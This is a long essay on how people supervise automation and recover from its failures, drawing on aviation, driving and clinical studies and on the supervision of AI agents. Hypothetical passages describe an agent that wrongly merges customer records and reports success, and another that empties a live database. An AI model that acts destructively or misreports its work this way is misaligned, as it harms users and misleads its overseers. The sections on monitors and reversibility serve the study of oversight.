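Everyone in these studies had learned the job before the automation could weaken their skills, so the evidence doesn't cover trainees who have had AI from their first day. Casner's pilots had strong early training in hand-flying and navigation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce that training. The Polish doctors were all experienced, and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices.

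*Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, was written by eye clinicians and researchers in London and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department. According to Eye News, a publication for eye specialists, they call the failure to acquire a skill "never skilling" and also warn of "mis-skilling", or learning it wrongly. They recall the "children of the magenta line", pilots so used to following the coloured route on their screens that they could not fly well by hand. They also cite evidence that learners develop shallower knowledge with AI tools than through self-directed study.

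According to the paper, the comparison with aviation holds for the basic risk that people lose skills they leave to a machine. It is weaker on measurement, because airlines already monitor how well pilots fly by hand, while the paper recommends that hospitals start assessing clinicians without AI. Errors also come to light much faster in aviation. A pilot who drifts 300 feet from her altitude hears an alert within moments, but a doctor who misses an adenoma may not learn of it for years, if at all, so she could get steadily worse without any single examination seeming to go wrong.

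Whether someone has lost a skill or never learned it affects how well they recover when automation fails. Suppose a coding agent empties a company's live database. A programmer who restored databases by hand for ten years before she had an agent may have forgotten the commands and need a refresher, but she knows that there should be a backup and a log of recent changes, and roughly in what order to use them. A colleague who has only worked with agents still needs to learn the job. She may not know what to look for, and if she asked another agent, she would have trouble judging whether its plan was safe.

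*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that using AI while learning new tasks hinders the development of reasoning, so some users may never gain the knowledge they need to step in. It also cites initial evidence that people who write essays with language models show reduced brain connectivity. This does not show that they later write or think worse on their own, and it is even weaker evidence about programmers.

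To test never skilling, researchers would have to assign beginners at random to learn with or without AI, then give both groups the same problems to solve unaided. The problems should include finding faults in code that someone else wrote, since a supervisor of coding agents must do that when something breaks. A single lesson and a quiz could show whether AI gets in the way of learning at the start, but not whether the difference lasts, because a beginner who learns less in the first hour may catch up over the next year.

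Evidence on long-term use is even thinner. The Polish study compared periods of about three months, and the Japanese one lasted three years at one centre, with AI that performed a single narrow task. Coding agents do much more of their users' work and have not existed long enough for a decade-long study of programmers who use them. The colonoscopy centres had detection rates from before they introduced AI. A software team that never recorded how well its members could find faults unaided can test them now, but it can't tell whether they have got worse.

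## The first minutes after a failure

Someone who still has the awareness and skill to take over from a machine can fail because there isn't enough time. To recover, a person has to notice the failure, work out what is wrong and put it right before it is too late:

*d* + *u* + *a* < *T*

Here *d* is the time to detect that something is wrong, *u* the time to understand it, *a* the time to take the right action, and *T* the time between the failure and the point of no return.

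In a hypothetical paint factory, an automatic controller mixes water and dye in a large tank. The water valve jams open, and the tank starts to gain 600 litres a minute. It has room for another 6,000 litres, so it will overflow in ten minutes. After one minute, an alarm warns that the mixture is too thin. The operator assumes that the dye pump is failing and spends nine and a half minutes checking it. Then she looks at the tank level, realizes that too much water is coming in, and closes a hand valve in 30 seconds. By then, 11 minutes have passed since the valve jammed and the tank has been overflowing for a minute, so she would have been half a minute late even if she could have closed the valve instantly.

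She could also have made things worse by acting sooner. Suppose she turns up the dye pump as soon as the alarm sounds, adding another 300 litres a minute. The tank has 5,400 litres of room left and now gains 900 a minute, so it overflows seven minutes after the failure instead of ten. If she then found the real cause after six minutes of checking, she would finish seven and a half minutes after the failure. That would be half a minute too late, but it would have been soon enough if she had left the pump alone.

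Crews can run out of time at different stages. The Asiana pilots noticed their low speed only after most of their last 25 seconds had passed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew found the right switches on their 737 MAX, but too late for the usual remedy to work easily.

### Failures that an autopilot hides

Automation can hide a problem until much of the time to respond has passed. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023) describes two accidents in which an autopilot did this by correcting for a fault.

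In February 1985, one engine of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, lost power at 41,000 feet. While the crew tried to restart it, the autopilot countered the roll caused by the uneven thrust, and so hid how close the aircraft was to going out of control. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, he had no time to adapt. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

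On Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, a Boeing 737-500 that took off from Jakarta in January 2021, the left engine's thrust lever moved back during a right turn while the right one stayed at climb power. The aircraft slowly began rolling left, and the crew didn't notice until an alert warned them about the bank angle. By then the autopilot was holding the control column fully to the right to correct for the uneven thrust. This apparently made the crew think they were banking too far right, so the pilot responded quickly to the alert by steering left, which was the wrong direction. The aircraft rolled over and crashed, killing everyone aboard.

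Van den Eijkel tested whether pilots detect such problems later with the autopilot on. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulator both by hand and on autopilot, and faced an engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice in each condition. Detection times did not differ significantly for the engine failure, and the difference for the ice was only marginally significant, possibly because flying by hand gives pilots clearer cues but leaves them less attention for the instruments. Pilots who rested their hands on the controls detected problems significantly sooner. They could feel the autopilot's corrections, but they may also have been more watchful in general.

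### Startle and surprise

An alarm or a sudden movement may alert the crew to a problem, but it can also make it harder to think. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between two reactions that writers on aviation often confuse.

Startle is a fast bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. The facial muscles start to react within about 14 milliseconds. If the threat seems real, the heart speeds up and the body releases stress hormones.

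Surprise is a person's reaction to something that doesn't fit their expectations and that they can't immediately explain. It may develop slowly, and people can also be surprised when something doesn't happen, such as when an autopilot doesn't begin an expected descent.

Startle and surprise can occur separately. A pilot may flinch at thunder they expected, or be puzzled by a strange reading without being frightened.

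The effects of startle are strong but brief. According to Diarra and colleagues, it disrupts simple movements for up to about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and impairs people's ability to process information for 30 to 60 seconds. These figures come largely from old laboratory studies that used loud noises. In one of them, 108 naval ratings heard a recorded sonic bang while matching symbols, and they performed worse for 17 to 31 seconds. Half a minute is longer than the Asiana crew had after passing 500 feet.

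Annemarie Landman and her colleagues, researchers in the Netherlands, have proposed a model of how startle and surprise combine. It builds on Klein's idea that people interpret what they see through a frame. As Diarra and colleagues describe it, the model works roughly as follows:

1. In normal work, a pilot perceives something, interprets it with the help of her frame, acts, and checks the result. Each result that fits strengthens the frame.
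2. If she quickly and automatically judges something to be a threat, it startles her and her stress rises. This doesn't by itself require a new frame.
3. If what she observes differs from her expectations by more than some threshold, she is surprised. She then has to work out the cause and perhaps replace her frame, which takes deliberate effort.
4. Stress interferes with this effort. It draws attention to whatever stands out most and pushes people from analysis towards intuition. She may adopt a frame that only partly fits because she has used it recently.
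5. Failing to find an explanation adds to her stress, which makes reframing harder still. In the worst case she has no frame left, and reacts to one alarm or reading after another without a plan.

In the time budget, startle briefly delays everything, while surprise mainly lengthens *u*. Together they could cause a longer delay than the sum of their separate delays, because a frightened pilot also takes longer to reframe the situation. Landman's group assembled the model from existing theories of attention, stress and sensemaking, so experiments are still needed to measure how much each step matters.

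### Why the work grows as the time shrinks

As an emergency develops, stress and a growing workload both make reframing harder. Under the escalation principle that Woods and Sarter describe, crews have to do more monitoring, discussion and computer work. An interface with many menus may seem adequate on a quiet day but take a crew too long to use in an emergency.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can use up the budget. Suppose a crew needs 40 seconds of undivided attention to work out what is wrong. If flying the aircraft, silencing alarms and using the computer take up a share *s* of their attention, the diagnosis takes

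*u* = 40 ÷ (1 − *s*) seconds

They need 80 seconds if half their attention is taken up, and 200 seconds if four-fifths is. Real attention doesn't divide so neatly, and people also lose time whenever they switch tasks. Meanwhile, the failure may be getting worse, so *T* may fall as *u* rises.

A remedy that looks slow may therefore be the best one if it reduces the other work. An operator who can safely stop a process should usually do so before diagnosing it, because stopping it extends *T* and frees her attention. A pilot can't stop an aircraft, but he can get some of the same benefit by levelling the wings and holding a safe attitude.

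### Emergencies that pilots expect, and the same ones unannounced

In 2013, Steve Casner of NASA and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a test of whether training prepares pilots for real emergencies. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them three emergencies: an aerodynamic stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose.)

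The pilots had practised all three emergencies. When the experimenters presented them as in training, all 18 pilots responded correctly to each, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), the journal society's summary of the study. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Diarra and colleagues add that the pilots took longer to respond.

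Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) write in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* that Casner's study found no significant difference between expected and unexpected events, which contradicts both of these accounts.

The pilots evidently knew how to respond to a stall or a failed engine. Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills let them skip a step, because pilots who know which emergency is coming don't have to recognize it. In a drill *u* is close to zero, so a perfect score shows only that the pilot can carry out the rest of the response.

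Other experiments also found that pilots do much worse when they are unprepared. Kinney and O'Hare gave 22 pilots an engine failure in a simulator. None crashed when they expected the failure, but when they didn't, only 54.5% landed safely, and the rest crashed or tried to land on water. The unexpected failure also raised their heart rate by about nine beats a minute, and they looked around their instruments less. Landman's group gave 20 airline pilots both an expected and an unexpected stall, and only 75% followed the standard recovery procedure correctly when the stall was unexpected. The experimenters had distracted the pilots just beforehand by asking them to rate how sick they felt, so some of the errors may be due to distraction rather than surprise.

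#### Which of the two slows thinking?

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short flights alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft. Six of the flights included an event, such as a lightning strike, a blank display, a false stall warning or cargo that slid noisily towards the tail. As they flew, the pilots listened to spoken numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. After each flight they rated from 1 to 5 how much the event had startled them and how much it had surprised them.

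Pilots took 49 milliseconds longer to answer for each additional point of startle. Surprise had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for startle and for differences between flights and pilots.

The effect of startle was small. Answers were about a fifth of a second slower at the highest rating than at the lowest, four points below. An engine failure, which made the pilot counter the aircraft's tendency to turn and roll, had a larger effect, slowing answers by 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, whatever the pilot's ratings. Chen and colleagues note that nobody was in danger, so a real emergency would probably startle pilots more.

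The result for surprise is weak evidence about reframing. Pilots reported whether the event was unexpected and whether they had seen it coming, but not how hard it was to explain. Landman's model predicts trouble when the explanation is hard to find. A blank screen is unexpected, but a pilot can see at once what has happened and look at the backup. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may not have been complex enough. Their measurements also ended 28 seconds after each event, whereas a crew with a wrong explanation may keep it for minutes.

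Experienced pilots slowed down less, perhaps because they did more of the flying by habit, leaving them more attention for the numbers.

#### Urgency and familiarity

Peng and colleagues studied how the urgency of an event affects trainee pilots. In one experiment, 27 trainees flew a simulated single-engine Cessna, which they knew well. They faced a non-urgent event, the loss of some instruments, and an urgent one, a stall. In another experiment, 25 trainees flew a less familiar twin-engine aircraft. They faced a similar loss of instruments and an engine failure, and also flew once without any problem. The error score measures how far the trainees strayed from the required heading, altitude and speed.

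| Aircraft and event | Error score | Heart rate (beats per minute) | Anxiety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-engine, instruments lost | 0.064 | 85.3 | 33.5 |
| Single-engine, stall | 0.073 | 86.6 | 33.4 |
| Twin-engine, no event | 0.040 | 84.8 | 32.3 |
| Twin-engine, instruments lost | 0.040 | 84.6 | 33.9 |
| Twin-engine, engine failure | 0.194 | 91.2 | 41.0 |

Compared with the lost instruments, the urgent event made errors almost five times as large in the unfamiliar aircraft and raised heart rate and anxiety. In the familiar aircraft, it made errors slightly larger and had no significant effect on heart rate or anxiety. Peng and colleagues conclude that familiarity protects trainees from the effects of urgency.

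The experiments can't show whether that is true, because the emergency, the flight and the trainees changed along with the aircraft. An engine failure may be harder to handle than a stall. It also pushes the aircraft off its speed and heading, so the score partly reflects the fault rather than the pilot's performance. The loss of instruments caused larger errors in the familiar aircraft than in the unfamiliar one, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity helped. A better test would give trainees the same failure in both aircraft.

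### Taking back the wheel

A driver may have only a few seconds to take over when a car's automation fails, and if it fails silently, the driver gets no alert to do so.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested 20 people in a simulator with failures of this kind. The car steered itself around a bend at about 18 miles per hour and then began to drift without warning. The driver had to notice, pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over, and steer back. The failure had 28 versions, and the time before the car would have left its lane ranged from about two seconds to nearly twenty. In half the trials, drivers also had to count certain letters in a stream of spoken letters.

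Drivers took longer to respond to slower drifts. For each extra second before the car would leave the lane, they took over about 0.64 seconds later, so they gained only 0.36 seconds of margin. The averages below are from the study's statistical model and are for drivers without the letter task.

| Car would leave its lane after | Driver takes over after | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
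| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

Less urgent failures were therefore safer, but by less than the extra time would suggest. A slow drift is harder to see, and drivers may wait for several small signs before they react. A designer who gives drivers five more seconds should expect later reactions to use up some of that time.

Drivers doing the letter task, which used only their hearing, responded later, reducing the margin by about a tenth of a second. Their first steering correction was also about 12% smaller for the same degree of urgency. The evidence is more mixed for takeovers that the car requests. Mole and colleagues report that mental load generally slows these too, but that a meta-analysis found little effect from tasks that involve only listening.

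These delays did little harm in the simulator, where drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But the average delay doesn't show how often drivers respond dangerously late. When a failure leaves two seconds to take over, Mole and colleagues' model predicts that 1.3% of takeovers come too late without the letter task and 4.4% with it. Response times varied mostly within individuals, so the same driver could respond quickly on one trial and slowly on the next. Choosing drivers with good average reactions would therefore not remove the slow responses.

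Mole and colleagues regard their predictions as a best case because every trial contained a failure, the drivers kept their hands on the wheel, and there was no traffic. Earlier research on requested takeovers suggests that people who are not expecting one take about a second longer. On a typical motorway bend, a car that stops turning leaves its lane after 2.7 seconds. The average driver in this study would take over after about 1.4 seconds, leaving 1.3 seconds before the car left the lane. An extra second of delay would leave only 0.3 seconds, and they count anything under 0.5 seconds as too late. With that delay, their model predicts that more than three-quarters of such failures would end outside the lane.

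People also need time to regain full control after they take over. In earlier studies, drivers often responded to an obvious silent failure within one or two seconds but took considerably longer to steer steadily. They had little to work out, since someone who sees the car heading for the verge knows which way to turn. Pilots whose instruments disagree have a harder problem because they must also work out what is wrong.

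### Air France Flight 447

On the night of 31 May to 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying while the other monitored. The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet when its speed readings failed. Less than four and a half minutes later it hit the Atlantic, and everyone aboard died.

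Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later. The times below are counted from when the autopilot disconnected and come from the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. A displayed speed falls from about 275 to 60 knots. The flying pilot says he has the controls and raises the nose. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
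| 0:11 | The monitoring pilot says "we’ve lost the speeds". |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying pilot applies full power and raises the nose. |
| about 1:01 | The three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots, and he keeps raising the nose. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. Within seconds all the recorded speeds become invalid and the warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
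| 1:57 | The flying pilot says he has no more displays. |
| about 2:12 | He lowers the nose. The speeds become valid again, and the stall warning restarts. |
| 4:12 | The ground-proximity warning sounds. |
| 4:23 | The recording ends, with the nose still 16 degrees up. |

The pilots detected the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds and acted even sooner. But the flying pilot's nose-up inputs made the aircraft climb to about 38,000 feet and lose speed. By the time the displays agreed again, the crew had to detect and understand a second failure, a stall that their response to the first had helped cause.

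Recovery was probably still easy just before the continuous stall warning. The monitoring pilot had asked his colleague several times to descend, and his colleague had lowered the nose to about six degrees. The roll was under control, and the wings were meeting the air at slightly less than five degrees. After the warning started, the colleague raised the nose again. We can only infer from these figures that recovery would have been easy, because the recorders can't show what the aircraft would have done with different inputs.

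#### What the record supports

The flight recorders captured the control inputs, the warnings and most of the displayed speeds, but not the speeds on the right-hand display in front of the flying pilot. The BEA inferred that ice had blocked the speed sensors, which AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes as the "likely" cause of the false readings.

BEA's presentation of its *Final Report* (2012) lists the crew's failure to link the loss of airspeed readings with the appropriate procedure as one of the steps that led to the accident, although both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. Geven's explanation would suggest that the exercise may have been too predictable to teach them to recognize the problem, but the record doesn't show this.

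The crew called out the lost speeds almost immediately, so poor monitoring is a weak explanation for the start of the accident. Nearly all the pilots in Casner's 2014 simulator study first reacted as the crew did, setting off the stall warning when their airspeed readings were wrong, though nearly all of them found the cause.

The flying pilot may have been startled. In the first seconds he moved the side-stick quickly and repeatedly from one side almost to the other. This fits startle, but it also fits a pilot unused to flying the aircraft by hand at that height, in the backup control mode it had just entered. Nobody recorded his heart rate, so it can't be used to check for startle. Even if startle explains the first half-minute, its direct effects should have mostly passed by about one minute, and he held the nose up long after that. Lasting stress could have kept interfering with his thinking,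 as Landman's model predicts, but this is also an inference.

The voice recording can't show why the crew did not respond to 54 seconds of stall warning. The BEA's history of the flight quotes none of the pilots mentioning a stall. They may not have taken in the warning, or they may have distrusted it because the displayed speeds had just been wrong. Peng and colleagues attribute the crew's behaviour to cognitive tunnelling, in which people concentrate on one threat and neglect other information.

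The stall warning itself may have misled the crew. It stopped when the recorded speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was deep in the stall, and started again soon after the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake, although the record doesn't show whether he did. This can't explain how the stall began, because the misleading sequence came more than a minute after the continuous warning had started.

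In some ways the captain had the hardest task, because he had seen none of the events that led up to the stall. He entered the cockpit to find the aircraft falling, with invalid speed readings and no stall warning. He had to work out what was happening in less than the two minutes and 46 seconds that remained on the recording. His position fits the escalation principle, since there was more to find out than at any earlier point and the displays had become less helpful.

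### When the failure is an AI agent's

A person who supervises an AI agent often has hours or days to recover from a failure. Losing half a minute to startle hardly matters then, but pursuing a wrong explanation can still use up the time. The supervisor also has to find out where the damage is, which a pilot doesn't usually have to do.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records. The agent makes 1,200 merges, finishes at nine on Saturday morning, and reports success. At nine on Monday, a customer complains that she can see a stranger's orders. The company will send its invoices at nine on Tuesday, so *T* is 72 hours and *d* is already 48 hours.

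The developer could restore Friday's backup, but that would erase the weekend's new orders. She could check all the merges by hand, but at two minutes each that would take 40 hours, and she has 24. If she spends two hours working out that the agent treated a shared telephone number as proof of a duplicate, she may find that only 90 merges depended on it. Checking those would take three hours, leaving her 19 to spare.

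In this case, time spent understanding the failure saves far more time on the repair, whereas in a cockpit the two tasks mostly compete for time. She still has to identify the cause correctly. If she misses that the agent also merged people with the same name and postcode, she will repair the 90 records, believe she has finished, and send some customers' invoices to strangers. She could make a worse mistake on Monday morning by treating the complaint as an isolated typing error and closing the case.

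The escalation principle may apply here too. If the agent is still running, the damage grows as she investigates, so she should stop it first. If she asks another agent to repair the records, she has a second set of changes to check when she is busiest.

Researchers have used flight and driving simulators to time people's responses to a fraction of a second, but there seems to be no comparable body of experiments on how people recover from an agent's errors. Researchers could hide a known error in an agent's work and record when its user first suspects a problem, stops the agent, identifies the cause and finds the last damaged item. Without that last measurement, a developer who quickly repaired one record but missed 89 others would seem to have made an excellent recovery.

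## What design, training and rules can do

The warehouse supervisor could have prevented most of the damage by reading a dial, so an obvious first remedy is to get people to check. Other remedies act later, by making a failure easier to notice, its cause easier to find, or the right response easier to carry out.

### Getting people to check

Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still missed many of its failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether it helps trainees to see such failures for themselves. They trained engineering students on the simulated life-support system used in Manzey's other experiments, and warned all of them that the aid could fail. During training, the aid detected all ten faults for about half the students and missed two for the rest, who were given feedback so that nobody overlooked the misses.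 Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Only warned of failures | Also saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

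The groups were tiny (the 18% is two people out of 11), but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to attribute to chance. By the second, the other students had also experienced a real failure, and the advantage was gone. So the training mainly improved people's response to the first failure, which may be the only one that matters in a cockpit.

The training reduced omission errors but not commission errors. Bahner and colleagues report the opposite result from an earlier study, in which trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully but watched no more closely while the aid was silent. The drop in omission errors is further evidence that *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is too pessimistic about training.

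Trainers therefore have to demonstrate every type of failure they want people to look for. That is feasible for a cockpit alert, but a language model can fail in too many ways to list. Staff who have seen an AI assistant invent a legal citation may still trust its arithmetic. The students also took the test on the day of their training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts through months of uneventful use.

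Another approach is to give people the automated task back now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people supervise an automated engine monitor in three half-hour sessions while they also steered and managed fuel. In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine monitoring by hand for ten minutes. Another group did so only if they had been detecting too few failures, and the control groups never did. All the groups were poor at detecting failures for the first 40 minutes. Afterwards, both groups that had taken the task back detected significantly more.

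Ten minutes out of 90 is not much time, but the average benefit of such schemes is also modest. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. Adaptive automation improved failure handling and related safety measures by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). A gain of 0.30 means that the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 62% of people without it. Some of the comparison groups had no automation, so part of the gain may come from having any automation, adaptive or not.

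Several studies found no clear benefit, mostly when the workload was low. Johnson also reports that some people became anxious when the system took over in response to their poor performance, and that unexpected switching could leave them unsure whether they or the system was doing the task. Such switching is an indirect mode change, so a remedy for complacency can cause automation surprise.

#### Answering before the AI does

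An AI adviser can withhold its answer until the user has recorded their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this to prevent anchoring, in which people's judgement shifts towards an answer they see early. The dermatologists who used CORA worked this way, but when it contradicted a correct answer of theirs, they still abandoned that answer about a third of the time, so the protection is at best partial.

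In a 2021 online experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared designs that force people to think with designs that only explain the AI's advice. The first kind made people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Customers who are given the choice may therefore turn these designs off.

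Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's also takes time. A radiologist who reads every scan first saves no reading time. The method also doesn't work for a manager who wants a contract summarized because she can't read it herself, since she has no judgment to record.

#### Confidence scores and explanations

If a system displays its confidence level, people could save their checking for doubtful cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that a model's confidence score helped people adjust their trust from case to case, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. A low score indicates that the machine may be wrong, but people still need information the machine lacks to correct it.

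Explanations have worked less well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that users rarely study them in detail, that they can be wrong, and that they can lead users to trust the system more than they should. CORA's citations may have had this effect on some of the dermatologists.

#### Planted errors

Employers can also insert known errors into an AI system's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests treating missed errors as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining.

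Suppose a reviewer normally catches 90% of errors and her employer plants one test error each working day. If the employer acts when she misses at least four of ten test errors, it will wrongly suspect an attentive reviewer about 1% of the time and identify a reviewer whose detection rate has fallen to 50% about 83% of the time. But the check takes two weeks, and she could approve many bad requests during that time.

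The planted errors give her something to find, which may keep her looking. But someone has to remove every one she misses before it does damage, and she may learn to recognize planted errors rather than real ones. According to the paper, planting errors is also workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge performance.

### Seeing what the system is doing

Checking helps only if people can tell from what they see that something is wrong. Two of the 14 design rules in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) address this. One is to make each important signal easy to distinguish from those around it. The other is to show current data beside past values and the system's predictions.

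The receiver on the *Royal Majesty* followed neither rule. It showed a small "DR", for dead reckoning, when it could have shown how long ago it last had a satellite signal and how far the ship might have drifted since. An officer could then have seen the problem growing without knowing how dead reckoning worked.

Eight designers and human-factors specialists tried an early version of the rules, and another 13 tried a revised one. They judged whether various products followed the rules and commented on the wording. These trials can show that the rules are usable, but nobody measured whether operators notice failures sooner with displays that follow them.

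With AI agents, designers more often have to decide what information to leave out. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to work out which two US cities, among those where presidents were born, are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and reading the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour.

A well-chosen plot can be better than a full log for spotting errors. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, one task was to classify the leg movements of fruit flies. Before looking at the results, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a left and a right leg. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, an earlier step had gone wrong.

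That plot can't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. Each label then describes the wrong moment, but the lines still alternate.

In another task, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used one fly to represent them all, and by luck the answer was close enough to pass. The researchers discovered this only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. This would make such a review quicker, but someone would still have to suspect a result that looked right.

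#### Automatic monitors

A second program can watch the agent and stop it or call a person when something looks wrong. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that the need for such monitoring depends on how much harm an action could do, whether anyone can undo it, and how freely the agent can choose its tools. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor will overwhelm people or miss critical failures.

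Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps a week, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 109 alerts, nine of them real. A stricter setting might catch 60% and wrongly flag 0.1%. The user would get about 16 alerts, six of them real, but the monitor would miss four harmful steps. Assuming she would read all 16 alerts properly, the more sensitive setting is better only if she would recognize more than six of the nine real alerts among the 109.

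#### Inspecting and reversing an agent's work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that agents finish a logical unit of work and then show all the proposed changes together. The agent that merged 1,200 customer records could have prepared the merges without making them, and grouped them by the evidence for each. The developer would then have seen a group of 90 merges based only on a shared telephone number. She might still have approved them, but they would have been easier to notice as a group than as 90 separate requests spread among 1,110 others.

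Being able to reverse an agent's actions gives people more time to correct its mistakes. If the company can undo the merges at any time before it sends its invoices, discovering a mistake late does little harm. A pause button only stops the damage from growing. It makes sense to require approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, and let the agent make reversible changes freely, with a record of each.

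### Practising the response

Predictable drills may spare pilots the work of recognizing an emergency, so unpredictable ones should give them practice at it. Landman's group tested this in a small controlled trial published in 2018. Two groups of pilots practised handling control problems in a simulator, one with varied, unpredictable scenarios and the other with predictable ones. In a later test with an unexpected problem, the pilots who had trained on unpredictable scenarios were better at applying what they had learned.

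This is good evidence that the order and variety of practice matter, not just the hours. But the test came soon after the training, and airlines need the effect to last until the next simulator session, usually months later.

Trainers can also teach pilots a short routine to use just after a shock. Landman's group developed one called COOL: calm down, observe, outline, lead. In their 2020 trial, pilots who had learned it made better decisions after startling events than a control group, though the routine could also interfere with more urgent actions. Spending ten seconds calming down is reasonable when a crew has several minutes to respond, but not when it is 200 feet above the ground.

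Checklists are a much older remedy. CASA's *Safety behaviours* (2019), a guide from the Australian aviation regulator, traces them to the crash of a prototype Boeing bomber in October 1935. The test pilots had forgotten to release a lock on the flight controls. Boeing responded with written lists to use at take-off, in flight, and before and after landing, so that crews no longer had to remember every step.

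A checklist helps people act once they know which one applies. The crew with the fuel imbalance followed the fuel-leak checklist and shut down a healthy engine. The pilots of Air France 447 never connected the loss of their airspeed readings with the procedure for it. A better checklist would have done little for either crew unless it also helped them diagnose the problem correctly.

Designers can also limit the harm from a wrong action. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, contrast Airbus, whose aircraft normally refuse control inputs that would lead to a loss of control, with Boeing, whose aircraft warn pilots but let them override the limit. They don't consider either approach inherently safer. Airbus's limits depend on good sensor data. When Air France 447's speed readings failed, the aircraft lost the protection that could have prevented its stall.

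### When one remedy undermines another

Warnings about an AI adviser's errors can make people reject its good advice. The dermatologists corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing correct advice from CORA, and gave up 17 right answers after seeing wrong advice. A warning that prevented half of those 17 losses would have saved eight or nine answers, but it would have done more harm than good if it had also stopped the doctors from making more than about 8% of the 110 corrections. A warning helps more if it applies to particular cases where the adviser is likely to be wrong.

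Frequent requests for approval lead to approval fatigue. Grouping them reduces interruptions but makes each decision harder to understand. A developer who gets five large batches a day instead of 200 small requests may read only the summary of each batch before approving it.

When people practise without automation, they lose some of its benefit. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, as in the trials that Budzyń's group cites, a clinic that switches it off for one examination in ten will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. That loss may be worth accepting if the practice keeps doctors competent for when the AI fails. But if the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell because they were making less effort, more unaided work alone may not help.

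There is little evidence on how much practice people need. None of the studies in Johnson's review measured long-term skill. Two tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Kahn and colleagues use two missile-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS, to show how two organizations can give people different roles with much the same technology and degree of automation. In the most manual modes of both systems, an operator identifies each aircraft or missile on the radar. In the most automatic modes, the system identifies targets and fires unless someone stops it.

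Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. A later review criticized the training for relying on rote drills rather than developing judgement. Users also believed Patriot had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, so they had little reason to doubt it.

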